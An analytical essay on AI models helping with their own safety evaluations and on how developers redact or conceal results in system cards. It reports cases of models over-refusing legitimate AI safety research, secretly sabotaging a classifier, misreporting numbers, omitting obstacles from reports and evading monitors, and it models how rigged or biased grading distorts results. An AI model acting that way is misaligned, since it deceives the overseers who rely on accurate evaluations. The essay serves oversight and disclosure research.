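Model participation means using the model under evaluation to build, debug, run, grade, analyse or write up its own evaluation. Answering questions as the subject of an evaluation doesn't count, as when Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 about its own welfare before releasing it. Work by an earlier snapshot of the same model counts because the two share most of their training, but work by a previous model such as Opus 4.5 doesn't, although a closely related model may make many of the same mistakes.

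Developers have good reason to use models this way, because people don't have time to read every transcript. If an audit produces 3,000 long transcripts and a person needs ten minutes for each, reading them all takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

### What can go wrong in each role

A model that builds or debugs test software can change a score without anyone noticing. Suppose a hacking test crashes in 15 of 100 runs, and the model fixes this by having the software record each crash as a failed attempt. The test now runs smoothly, but a model that would have solved 60% of the tasks scores only 51%. The model could have made this change honestly, as a seemingly reasonable repair, or to appear less capable, and an engineer reading the code couldn't tell which.

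A model can also influence which tests exist by refusing to build some of them. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Opus 4.6 for software that would disguise test prompts so that another model couldn't recognise them as tests. Opus 4.6 refused because it thought the software would undermine safety evaluations, although it was meant to improve them. Anthropic worried that this odd reason was a cover story, but the model's activations suggested that it did perceive the request as harmful. On a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, Opus 4.6 refused 14% of the time, compared with around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models. Refusals are visible, and Anthropic found that rewording the request often got around them, but a team in a hurry might still drop the test.

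Some tests need a second party, such as a simulated user or an auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour. If the model under evaluation plays the auditor, it can use only the tricks it can generate, which may be the ones it resists best. Its simulated users may also write in a style that it recognises. A model trying to conceal bad behaviour could deliberately ask questions that are less likely to provoke it.

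A model used as a grader may score its own work too highly, or miss a fault because it would have made the same mistake. For example, if a model has learned the wrong safe dose for a medicine, it may recommend an unsafe dose to a user and then mark its own answer as correct.

A model that analyses results may also report a number other than the one it got. Anthropic studied a case in which Opus 4.6 worked out the right answer, 491, while reading the question, then got the wrong answer, 492, from a tool and reported the tool's result as 491. Anthropic traced the computation and concluded that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's, without any intent to deceive, although the model's activations after the substitution did represent it as deceptive. The reported number was correct in this case, but if a model expected a misbehaviour rate of 1% and its script returned 3%, the same substitution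 would put a false figure in the system card.

Finally, a model that drafts the report can leave things out. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) says that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A draft by such a model might give a test's score without mentioning that a third of the runs had failed to start, and an editor who saw only the draft would have no reason to ask about failed runs.

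### The Opus 4.6 debugging disclosure

The Opus 4.6 card gives the clearest account of a model helping with its own evaluation, under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through its coding tool Claude Code, to debug the evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the software meant to measure it. It also expected the problem to grow, because teams with little time may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but didn't describe them there.

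Anthropic nevertheless believed that the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6. Its argument has three premises:

1. Models trained under Anthropic's current practices are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.
2. Anthropic found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. A model without such goals poses no significant risk to the tests it helps to repair.

Anthropic stated only the first two reasons, but the conclusion also depends on the third, which is the weakest. Neither stated reason addresses honest mistakes. A well-intentioned model can still count crashes as failures, and an engineer in a hurry can still approve the change.

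Another result in the same card counts against the third premise. Anthropic asked several models to write a classifier, a program that flags certain content, for internal use. It designed the scenario so that the models would dislike the classifier's intended use, and implied that every flag would cost the company money. It checked whether they would secretly write a classifier that flagged too little. Opus 4.1, an older model, did so 0.8% of the time, in one case by "setting an impossibly high bar". Dislike of the task was enough to lead it to do this, without any larger plan. Someone who wanted to rig a safety test could use the same method.

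Opus 4.6 never sabotaged the classifier, which is the most direct evidence in its favour because the task resembles the work that Anthropic gave it. Anthropic cautioned that the scenario was contrived and somewhat leading, so the model may have recognised it as a test. Even a low rate of sabotage would matter if a company used a model extensively, because a model that sabotaged 0.8% of such tasks would have an 80% chance of sabotaging at least one in a set of 200. Ordinary debugging probably gives a model much less reason for sabotage, so the real risk per task should be lower.

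### Is the argument circular?

The obvious objection is that Anthropic's argument was circular, because it relied on Opus 4.6 being benign to defend the tests that were meant to show the model was benign. If Opus 4.6 had rigged the tests, Anthropic would still have found no evidence of bad goals.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 5% chance that its model has dangerous goals. A benign model gets a clean result 95% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time, if nobody tampers with the tests. Let $t$ be the chance that a dangerous model successfully rigs a test it would otherwise have failed. Its chance of a clean result is then

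$$0.2 + 0.8\,t.$$

| Chance that a dangerous model rigs the test | Its chance of a clean result | Chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 60% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 5.2% |

If a dangerous model would certainly rig the test, a clean result leaves the developer's estimate of the risk at about the original 5%. If rigging would succeed only half the time, a clean result should still lower the estimate, but by much less than a developer who ignored tampering would think.

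The charge of circularity is therefore only partly right. The second premise depends on tests that the model helped to repair, but the first doesn't, so only the second deserves less weight than Anthropic seemed to give it. Someone who already thought dangerous goals very unlikely in a model trained this way could accept the conclusion without relying on the tests, but someone who thought the chance was 30% would need better evidence than the second premise provides.

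The first premise presumably rests partly on Anthropic's tests of earlier Claude models, which found them mostly well-behaved. Anthropic said that its evaluation process "increasingly" relies on its models, so models may have helped with some of those earlier tests too. If so, the premise is less independent than it looks, though probably not by much, since the company relied less on its models then and has had longer to observe how the older ones behave in use.

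### Anthropic's best reply

Anthropic could answer that much of its evidence didn't pass through the repaired software. Its staff and pilot users had tried Opus 4.6 on real work before the release. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that has models run simulated businesses, tested the model's alignment. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation took part in the biology red teaming and assessed the model's hacking ability.

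Staff would probably notice if a model often lied to them, but not if it had slipped a single bad line into a scoring script. Apollo Research also tested the model, but the model recognised the tests so often that Apollo could say little about its alignment either way.

The reply is quite strong for dangerous capabilities. A model that rigged tests to look weak would presumably not have scored nearly 100% on Cybench or roughly reached the limit for ruling out AI R&D-4. Both rule-outs also relied heavily on people, through the staff survey and the biology trial with experts. Those methods have their own weaknesses, but a bug in the test software would have affected them less than it would have affected an automated score. The main uncertainty is that Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to "analyze results" and didn't specify in that passage which results.

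The reply is weaker for alignment, the subject of the second premise. Much of the alignment evidence came from automated audits, in which software runs thousands of conversations and models grade them. Anthropic could point out that its alignment assessment included unwelcome findings, such as that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without permission and had become better at carrying out suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. If the model was rigging the assessment in its own favour, it did so badly or very selectively. But its improved ability to avoid alerting monitors also means that it was better equipped than earlier models to tamper with something unnoticed.

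Anthropic was probably right that Opus 4.6 hadn't deliberately corrupted its tests. Honest mistakes are harder to rule out, because evidence about the model's goals doesn't show whether it made any. If Anthropic kept a history of the code changes, it could still check for both problems by having someone who didn't work on the original fixes review every change to the scoring code.

### Does a model favour its own work?

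Anthropic measured one kind of grading bias. It often has Claude models review transcripts, and Opus 4.5 was the grader in the automated audits of Opus 4.6. The company worried that a Claude model might, intentionally or not, judge another Claude model too leniently.

To test this, Anthropic gave the graders transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some of them the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The graders scored how safely the agent behaved, from 0 to 10. Anthropic told them either that Claude had written the transcript or that another company's leading model had, and compared the average scores. It ran the test with and without reminding the graders that they were Claude, and with and without having them write out their reasoning before scoring.

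Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts with the Claude label, especially after the reminder. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points out of 10.

That is reassuring for the automated audits, but less so for the sandbagging check on Opus 4.6, in which Sonnet 4.5 graded the 1,000 transcripts. If Sonnet 4.5 was told or inferred that the transcripts came from another Claude model, it may have graded them too leniently. A researcher then looked for sandbagging, but read only the transcripts that Sonnet 4.5 had flagged, so the review would have missed any that Sonnet 4.5 had wrongly passed.

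An average difference of 0.2 points could also hide a larger problem. The grader might raise every score very slightly, which would hardly matter, but the average would be the same if it raised one transcript in 50 from 0 to 10 and scored the rest fairly. If 2% of a model's transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, such a grader could miss all of it. This is an extreme case, and publishing the spread of the differences as well as the average would probably rule it out.

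The more basic limitation is that Anthropic tested only the effect of a label naming the author. A model that wasn't among the graders wrote the transcripts, so the test couldn't show whether a grader recognises its own style without being told who the author is, or whether it overlooks faults it shares with the model it is grading.

### An invented example of a biased grader

Suppose that two models, A and B, each misbehave in 2% of cases. Model A grades both, and misses 30% of its own faults but only 10% of B's. If the true rate is $p$, the share of faults that the grader misses is $f$, and it raises no false alarms, the reported rate is

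$$r = p\,(1-f).$$

The developer of A would report misbehavior rates of 1.4% for A and 1.8% for B, and readers would think that A misbehaves about a fifth less often. If A's true rate were 2.4%, the developer would report 1.68%, so A would still look better than B despite being worse.

Checking the grader's flags by hand won't reveal the faults it misses. Of 10,000 transcripts from A, 200 contain a fault. The grader flags 140 of them, and a person who reads those 140 will find every flag correct. The other 60 are among the 9,860 transcripts that the grader passed, and someone who read 500 of those at random would expect to find only about three with a fault.

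A check that takes less work is to plant transcripts with faults that people have already confirmed. Given 100 of these from each model, the grader should miss about 30 of A's and 10 of B's, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The developer can then divide each model's reported rate by $1-f$, which brings both back to 2%. This correction assumes that the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the natural ones, but faults that people have already found may be easier to spot.

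### Graders from the same family

Anthropic relied heavily on related models when it evaluated Opus 4.8 later in 2026. According to the card, Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts to screen them for worrying behaviour, and scored how well it followed its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, were the investigators in about 2,600 automated audit sessions.

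Opus 4.8 wasn't grading itself, so none of this is model participation in the strict sense. But Opus 4.7 came from the same developer and much the same training process, so as a grader it may share the new model's weaknesses and miss its mistakes.

Suppose two graders each miss 30% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss a fault only 9% of the time, so the second grader helps a lot. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both miss a fault about 26% of the time, so the second grader helps very little.

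Training can make these shared blind spots worse. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 partly on feedback from AI models. If the model giving the feedback couldn't recognise a fault, training wouldn't have removed it, and a grader with the same weakness would miss it in testing. The faults left after training would therefore tend to be the ones a related grader is worst at finding.

Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.8 card that scores from Opus 4.7 might carry that model's biases, and cited a self-preference test as evidence that favouritism did not explain the scores. The test compared labels, so it addressed favouritism but not blind spots the models share.

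There are still reasons not to dismiss these graders. With Opus 4.7 as the screener, Anthropic found unflattering behavior in about 0.1% of training episodes, in which Opus 4.8 tried to work out what would please a grader and its ideas strayed from what the task was meant to achieve. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.8, but on a smaller set of scenarios.

A biased grader can still rank related models correctly. If Opus 4.7 misses 30% of faults in every Claude model, true rates of 2% and 1% are measured as 1.4% and 0.7%, and the newer model still shows half the misbehaviour of the older one. A finding that Opus 4.8 behaves better than Opus 4.7 is therefore more trustworthy than the measured rate or a comparison with another company's model. But the ranking can also be wrong if the newer model's faults are subtler and the grader misses more of them.

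Using another company's model as a second grader would help, because its errors should overlap less with Claude's. But that model might grade a competitor's model too harshly, and developers may not want to send confidential transcripts to a rival. Having people grade a random sample avoids both problems but costs more.

### Disclosure in later cards

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic specified which models did the grading and investigating. It also had Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the system card, with access to internal Slack channels where staff discussed the card, and published the review. Mythos Preview found the assessment mostly accurate, but suggested that Anthropic acknowledge that no evaluation tested for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well in training for strategic reasons. It also suggested connecting a pattern in the pilot feedback more explicitly to the findings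 about Opus 4.8's internals, and confirming that a claim about late training applied to the snapshot being released.

These were good suggestions. The first identified an untested property and the third a possible proxy result. Readers can check criticisms like these, so they are useful even to readers who don't trust the reviewer. The reviewer's opinion that the assessment was mostly accurate is much less useful, because readers can't check it and it came from a model closely related to the one under review.

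In a section of the GPT-6.2 card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI warned that a model could corrupt research that later decisions rely on. For example, it "could alter evaluation code or results" or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. OpenAI added that such changes may look like ordinary work, and that they could compromise the safety measures for future models if they get past automated checks and human review.

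OpenAI goes further than Anthropic in one respect by considering how the damage could spread from one model's tests to its successors. But its warning covers only what a model could do, not whether GPT-6.2 Astra wrote, repaired or graded any of the tests in its own card. Anthropic did disclose this about Opus 4.6.

OpenAI had reason to take the threat seriously. One of its tests gives a model the code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and asks it to find the cause, which takes much the same skill as debugging an evaluation. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning. OpenAI said it had expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment for internal training and evaluation. thezvi thought that monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts,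 but expected this to become less reliable.

### What to disclose about a model's help

Readers need six facts to judge how much a model's help could have affected a result. The most basic is what the model did, because repairing the scoring code can change a score and drafting a paragraph of the report can't. The developer should also name the evaluations the model helped with. In the passage on debugging, Anthropic described the model's role but didn't name the evaluations, so readers have to treat every automated result in the card as possibly affected.

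Readers also need to know exactly which model version helped, because the risks differ between the release candidate, an early snapshot, a helpful-only version and the previous model. For example, an early snapshot may still have faults that later training removed, while the previous model has at least been through its own assessment.

How much damage a model can do to an evaluation depends on its write access. A grader that only reads transcripts and returns scores can misjudge them but can't delete them. A model that proposes code for an engineer to approve can do more harm, and a model that can directly change the scoring code or stored results can do the most.

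A statement that "humans reviewed the changes" isn't enough, because the reviewer may have read every line, run the new code on known cases, or glanced at a summary the model wrote. Anthropic itself worries about teams accepting changes they don't fully understand, which is a good reason to specify which of these happened and whether the reviewer looked at what the model passed as well as what it flagged.

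Finally, the developer should say whether it repeated any results without the model's help. This may not take much work if the developer has kept the transcripts, because people can score a random sample without running the tests again. If a faulty change altered the result in 10% of transcripts, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it altered only 1%, the developer would need about 300 for similar confidence. Rescoring transcripts won't reveal a fault that affects how the test runs, such as a tool that stops working, so the developer would have to rerun a few tasks with software that the model didn't touch.

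The whole disclosure for an invented model could read: "The release candidate repaired the software for 9 of our 60 evaluations and could not change scoring code without an engineer's approval. Engineers tested each repair on runs with known results. People then rescored 300 transcripts, and two results changed."

Models find real bugs, and without their help a rushed team might release results from broken tests. That is a fair reason to keep using them, and developers can do so while disclosing it, though some might object that the disclosure makes a useful practice look suspicious. A developer could also reduce the risk by letting the model under evaluation look for bugs while a person or an older model fixes the scoring code.

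Teams may find it difficult to work out afterwards how the model contributed to its own evaluation, particularly if engineers use a coding assistant all day and don't record which lines it wrote. They could keep such records only for scoring code, stored results and the tests used to rule out a dangerous capability, where a small change could alter the decision to release the model.

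## How security redaction differs from concealment

A developer can't safely publish everything about its tests. A system card that printed the questions from a biology test along with the model's correct answers would help people who want to use biology to cause harm. But a developer could also cite safety to leave out a result that only makes its model look bad, and the two omissions would look the same to readers.

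A developer redacts when it removes specific content from a published report, marks the removal and states the reason. It conceals when its omissions or wording leave readers with a false belief about what was tested or found. Suppose a developer finds a prompt that gets past one of its filters. It could write, "We found a prompt that defeats this filter in 40% of attempts, and have removed its wording until we repair the weakness." Readers would then know that the filter is weak without learning how to exploit it. If the developer instead deleted the finding and wrote that the filter "performed well in testing", readers would wrongly believe that it works.

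Concealment in this sense doesn't require bad intent, which outsiders can rarely prove, though there are exceptions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, describes how the drug company Merck purposely obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, which exposed many patients to cardiovascular risk.

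A marked redaction can conceal something too. If a developer puts a black bar labelled "technical details" over a failed safety test, readers will believe they are missing only technical details.

### Reasons that can justify a redaction

The best reason for removing information from a system card is that it would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. The harm would fall on people who had no say in whether it was published, and a developer can't take back a dangerous method once others have copied it. This reason often justifies removing the method but seldom the finding. For example, readers would learn a lot about the danger if a card reported that the model had corrected an error that stopped two experts, and an attacker would gain almost nothing from that statement.

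Developers also withhold test questions to keep them out of later models' training data. This justifies withholding the questions and answers until the developer retires the test, but it doesn't justify withholding the score. Developers also have good reason to withhold details of how to exploit an unrepaired weakness in a safeguard, but only temporarily.

Trade secrets, such as a training technique unknown to rivals, are the most contested reason for redaction. Withholding details about weapons, test questions and weaknesses protects the public or a test that the public benefits from, but withholding training techniques mainly protects the developer, which also decides what counts as a secret. The category can stretch to cover most of a system card, because almost everything in one has some commercial value. A bad safety result may have more than most, since customers who saw it might switch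 to a rival. The removed details can also be the evidence for a safety claim. If a developer argues that a new model is as safe as the last one because it trained both in much the same way, readers can't check the argument without knowing how it trained them.

Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping their training methods from competitors, some of which might be less careful. A company that had to publish those methods would probably respond by writing vaguer reports. But when a company withholds information for competitive reasons, it should distinguish those reasons from any others. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it left the training method and much else out of its GPT-4 report, so readers couldn't tell which reason applied to which omission.

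### What three official texts allow

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, lets developers redact the documents they publish under it where this is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the removed information for five years. The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53* (2025).

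The law doesn't define "character", but it presumably means the kind of information removed. A label that reads only "security" would give the justification but not the character. The redaction clause doesn't require the developer to show the removed text to anyone. Keeping the text for five years allows a later investigation, which should deter some abuse, but it doesn't help someone reading the card on release day. A separate clause bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

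The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to give a full report on each covered model to the AI Office, the European Union's supervisor for such models, usually by the time the model goes on the market. They may redact that copy only where national security law requires it. They need to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary may omit anything that would undermine the company's safety or security measures, as well as "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets.

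The code's rule on publication doesn't require the company to mark what it removed. Because the public version is a summary, readers can't tell whether the company removed a passage for security or only condensed it. The code is voluntary. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* describes it as a tool that helps companies show that they are meeting their obligations under the act, which are binding.

Governments have struggled with the same problem for much longer. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classifying US national security information, and no later order appears to have replaced it. It bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. A 1982 order, *Classifications of National Security Information*, uses nearly the same words, so the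 rule has outlasted several changes of government.

The 2009 order also requires officials who classify a document to mark which portions are classified, give a concise reason, and set a date or event at which the classification ends. If they have significant doubt about whether information needs classifying, they must leave it unclassified. People with access who think a classification is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and agencies must let them have it reviewed by an impartial official or panel.

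The order doesn't govern what AI companies leave out of their own reports, but its rule about embarrassment fits system cards well because the rule depends on why information is kept secret, not on its topic. The failure rate of a safeguard against biological weapons is sensitive, but a developer that removes it to avoid bad press isn't protecting anyone. The order's rule about competition doesn't fit them, because companies are supposed to compete and SB 53 expressly lets them protect trade secrets.

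A ban on redacting for bad motives is hard to enforce, though, because a developer hiding a mistake can claim a better motive. Readers need criteria that don't depend on knowing why the developer removed something.

### Five criteria for a redaction

None of these texts contains a complete test, so this section assembles five criteria from their provisions, the STREAM standard and METR's approach to reviewing Anthropic's redactions.

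1. The developer marks the gap, preferably at the place where it removed something.
2. It states what kind of content it removed and why.
3. It removes no more than that reason requires.
4. Someone independent sees the full text and says publicly whether the redactions are justified.
5. The published text supports the same conclusion as the full text.

Readers can check the first two themselves but need the independent reviewer for the third and fifth. The fourth comes mainly from McCaslin and colleagues. Where publishing sensitive details would be against the public interest, they recommend that developers give the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that party in the report. A trade secret doesn't obviously meet that condition, although the same procedure could cover it.

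The fifth matters most, because a redaction can satisfy the other four and still mislead. Let $q_F$ be the chance of danger that a careful reader would assign after seeing the full text, $q_P$ the chance after seeing only the published text, and $d^*$, as before, the highest chance at which a release without extra safeguards is acceptable. A redaction makes an unacceptable release look acceptable if

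$$q_P \le d^* < q_F.$$

Suppose the highest acceptable chance of danger is 5%. If the developer removes worrying evidence, readers of the published text might estimate a 3% chance when the full text would lead them to estimate 12%. If the developer removes reassuring evidence instead, they might estimate 8% when the full text would bring that down to 3%. In this second case, readers have to trust the developer's conclusion, but they don't think the model is safer than it is. A reviewer who has seen the removed evidence can reduce their reliance on the developer's word by confirming what the evidence supports.

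The official texts each cover some of the criteria:

| Criterion | SB 53 | EU code | Executive Order 13526 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap marked | Yes, but not necessarily in place | Not required | Yes, portion by portion |
| Kind and reason stated | Yes, as far as the reason permits | Not required | Reason required, unless stating it reveals a secret |
| No more removed than needed | Yes, redactions must be "necessary" | Partly, through a short list of purposes | Yes, and serious doubt favours openness |
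| Independent reader | Not required, but the developer keeps the original | Yes, the AI Office, which need not comment publicly | Insiders can ask for an impartial review |
| Same conclusion | Indirectly, through the ban on misleading statements | Not stated | Indirectly, through the ban on hiding errors |

### METR's reviews of the sabotage risk reports

Anthropic and METR had tried a more demanding arrangement before SB 53 took effect. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Anthropic's deployed models to be very low but not fully negligible in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR on 28 October 2025, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own policy.

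METR received redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR examined what Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the removals balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the removals as relatively small. They concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of internal research.

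Anthropic said it redacted text to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons covered the removed text and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in place, which gives readers some assurance that the rest of the text is intact.

Some of the removed text did affect the conclusion. It covered how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.1 was also low, so readers of the public version couldn't check that step. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for training, and some details of how the two Opus models differed. Readers still couldn't see the details, but they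 could see what kind of evidence they had to trust.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report. The published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR could publish the questions in its checklist of assumptions but not Anthropic's answers. An outside commentator wrote in *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* that the scheme seemed a great way to write risk reports without leaking sensitive information.

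Anthropic published its report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions and published both reviews on its website on 12 March. For about a month, readers had Anthropic's marks and reasons but no independent opinion of them. In the pilot, they had received all three on the same day.

The March version of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report had five redactions, each labelled in a footnote. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the labels mostly accurate. Anthropic labelled four passages as intellectual property, although METR found that one of them contained none and was commercially sensitive instead. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without doing much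 for the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have published part of one with fairly little harm. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

The redactions mostly met the criteria, with a small failure on the third. Anthropic's private answers to METR are more troubling. METR had asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers contained relevant facts that weren't in the report. For example, Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for incentives towards power-seeking, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic manual check suggested that those environments were no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also told METR that its test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score indicated.

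Neither fact was a redaction, because neither had been in the unredacted report. A reviewer who only compares the full text with the public one will miss anything the developer never wrote down. These omissions are closer to concealment, as defined above, than the five marked redactions, because someone who read only Anthropic's documents could easily have believed that the scan was complete and the side-task score was sound. They don't look self-serving, since the flawed score made the model seem more dangerous than it was. But the episode made METR think it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

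METR published both facts in its review, though it didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included them. METR also softened one criticism and dropped another because of other private answers, and readers have to trust its judgement on those changes.

An independent reader therefore needs to be able to question the developer as well as read the full text. The effectiveness of the external review rules in Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy will depend on whether reviewers can ask for facts that a risk report leaves out and can publish what they learn.

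### Missing questions, missing results and averages

A developer that publishes a score without the questions can easily meet the criteria by explaining that it withheld them to keep the test usable and by disclosing everything that wouldn't spoil it. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of questions, their format, the scoring method, and one example question with a response. If even one example would be hazardous, an outside party can vouch for the test.

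Under the European Commission's code, the AI Office also receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. Random selection stops the developer from choosing its best questions. Five samples are enough to expose a very poor test but too few to audit a fairly good one. If 20% of the questions are faulty, the chance that the five samples include at least one faulty question is 67%, but if only 2% are faulty, it is about 10%.

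"Further tests were run" is not a redaction if the developer gives neither a result nor a reason for withholding it. It may mislead readers more than silence would, because it suggests that the developer was thorough and that the results were fine. Readers should give the sentence no weight. The developer could turn it into a proper redaction by writing, "We ran two further tests of the model's ability to plan an attack. We have withheld the results because they would show which steps the model can help with. The UK AI Security Institute has seen them and agrees that they do not change our conclusion."

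A developer that calls a test confidential when it never ran the test is plainly concealing the omission, because readers will believe that a result exists and that somebody has looked at it. Depending on the danger involved, the statement could also break SB 53's rule against misleading statements. Developers must keep redacted information for five years, which would help an investigator discover the missing test, since the developer would have no result to produce.

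A developer can legitimately withhold whether it ran a test if it has a good reason, for instance because disclosing the test would reveal which kind of weapon worries a government. It should then write, "We do not disclose whether we tested this." That statement is not false, and readers can treat the property as untested.

Averages are a harder case, because the developer hasn't removed anything that it could mark as redacted. Suppose it tests a model on ten categories of harmful request, with 100 prompts in each. The model refuses 99% of the prompts in nine categories and 50% in the tenth, which covers building explosives. The average across all prompts is 94.1%. With only 20 explosives prompts and the same refusal rates, the average would rise to 97.9%, although the model would be no safer.

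Every number in such a report may be correct, but a reader would conclude that the model refuses dangerous requests reliably, and anyone with the full results would disagree. The average therefore fails the fifth criterion. Reuel and colleagues argued more generally that treating a benchmark as a single score removes the level of detail at which people can defend claims about a model. They recommended letting readers trace an aggregate result back to its parts. A developer doesn't have to publish every part, but it should report any category whose result would change the conclusion. If the explosives prompts are sensitive, it can redact them and still report the 50% result.

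### Withholding a weakness until it is repaired

The criteria are hardest to apply to a safeguard failure that the developer hasn't yet repaired, because a full account could cause immediate harm. The developer can usually report that the safeguard failed without revealing the method of attack. Readers need to know about the failure to judge the release, but they don't need the method, which is useful only to an attacker or a repair team. For example, readers could judge the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 from the six hours it took and the range of harmful queries it worked on, without seeing the jailbreak itself.

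Sometimes even revealing that a safeguard is broken would give away too much, and the developer may reasonably delay disclosing it. But until then, the developer can't rely on that safeguard in its argument for release. If a card says that a filter makes the model safe enough to sell, and the developer knows of a prompt that defeats the filter, then omitting the failure makes the card's conclusion false, whatever the reason for the delay. The developer would have to repair the filter first, release the model without that argument, or wait.

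The delay should also have an end. Secrecy protects users only while attackers don't know about the weakness. If attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding it independently, the chance that they have found it is about 60% after 90 days and 97% after a year. By then the secrecy protects very little, while buyers and researchers still believe that the safeguard works.

The Obama administration's order requires officials to set a date or event for ending secrecy, which is a useful model. For a weakness, the event would be the repair, but a developer that names only the repair could delay disclosure by delaying the repair. It should also set a date, and publish at whichever comes first. If the repair is late and publication would still be dangerous, the developer should be able to extend the date only if an outsider who has seen the problem agrees. The order's limits of 10 and 25 years are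 far too long for models that may be on sale for only a few months.

A notice in the card could read: "We have found a serious weakness in one of our safeguards. We will publish the details when we have repaired it, or on 1 March at the latest. The AI Security Institute has the full findings and has confirmed that our decision to release the model does not depend on this safeguard."

### Does a marked gap help attackers?

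Someone who works in security might object that the redaction notice is itself dangerous. An attacker who reads that a passage about the voice filter is missing "because the weakness is not yet repaired" knows to target that filter. If one of a product's 20 safeguards is broken, an attacker choosing at random has a 5% chance of picking it, and a notice that identifies it raises that chance to 100%.

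Some ways of marking a gap can themselves reveal a secret, and both SB 53 and the executive order allow for this. A California developer has to describe a redaction only as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and US officials can leave out a marking that would itself reveal something secret. The order also covers cases where several harmless items together reveal a secret, and a set of redaction marks could do the same.

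A developer can usually solve the problem by making the mark less precise. If the card opens with the statement "we have withheld one finding about our safeguards", the attacker still has the same 5% chance for each of the 20. Attackers presumably assume that any complex product has some unrepaired weakness, so they learn little from the statement, but readers learn that a finding is missing, which they could not otherwise have known.

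METR valued Anthropic's practice of marking each redaction in place because it showed that the rest of the text was complete. A less precise mark, such as a general notice, doesn't show this, but the independent reviewer can partly make up for it by confirming that nothing else is missing.

The objection that marking a redaction helps attackers also applies to only a few redactions. An attacker learns nothing useful from a note that the developer has withheld its test questions or a training technique that rivals would like to copy. A developer that cites security as its reason for not marking those redactions is probably protecting something else.

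### Reviewers who depend on the developer

If the developer chooses the reviewer, decides what it sees and perhaps pays it, critics can reasonably doubt that the reviewer will say anything damaging. Even an unpaid reviewer needs to stay on good terms with the developer to get access to the next model. The European Commission's code sets a high standard for independence, defining an independent external party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from its control in reaching conclusions.

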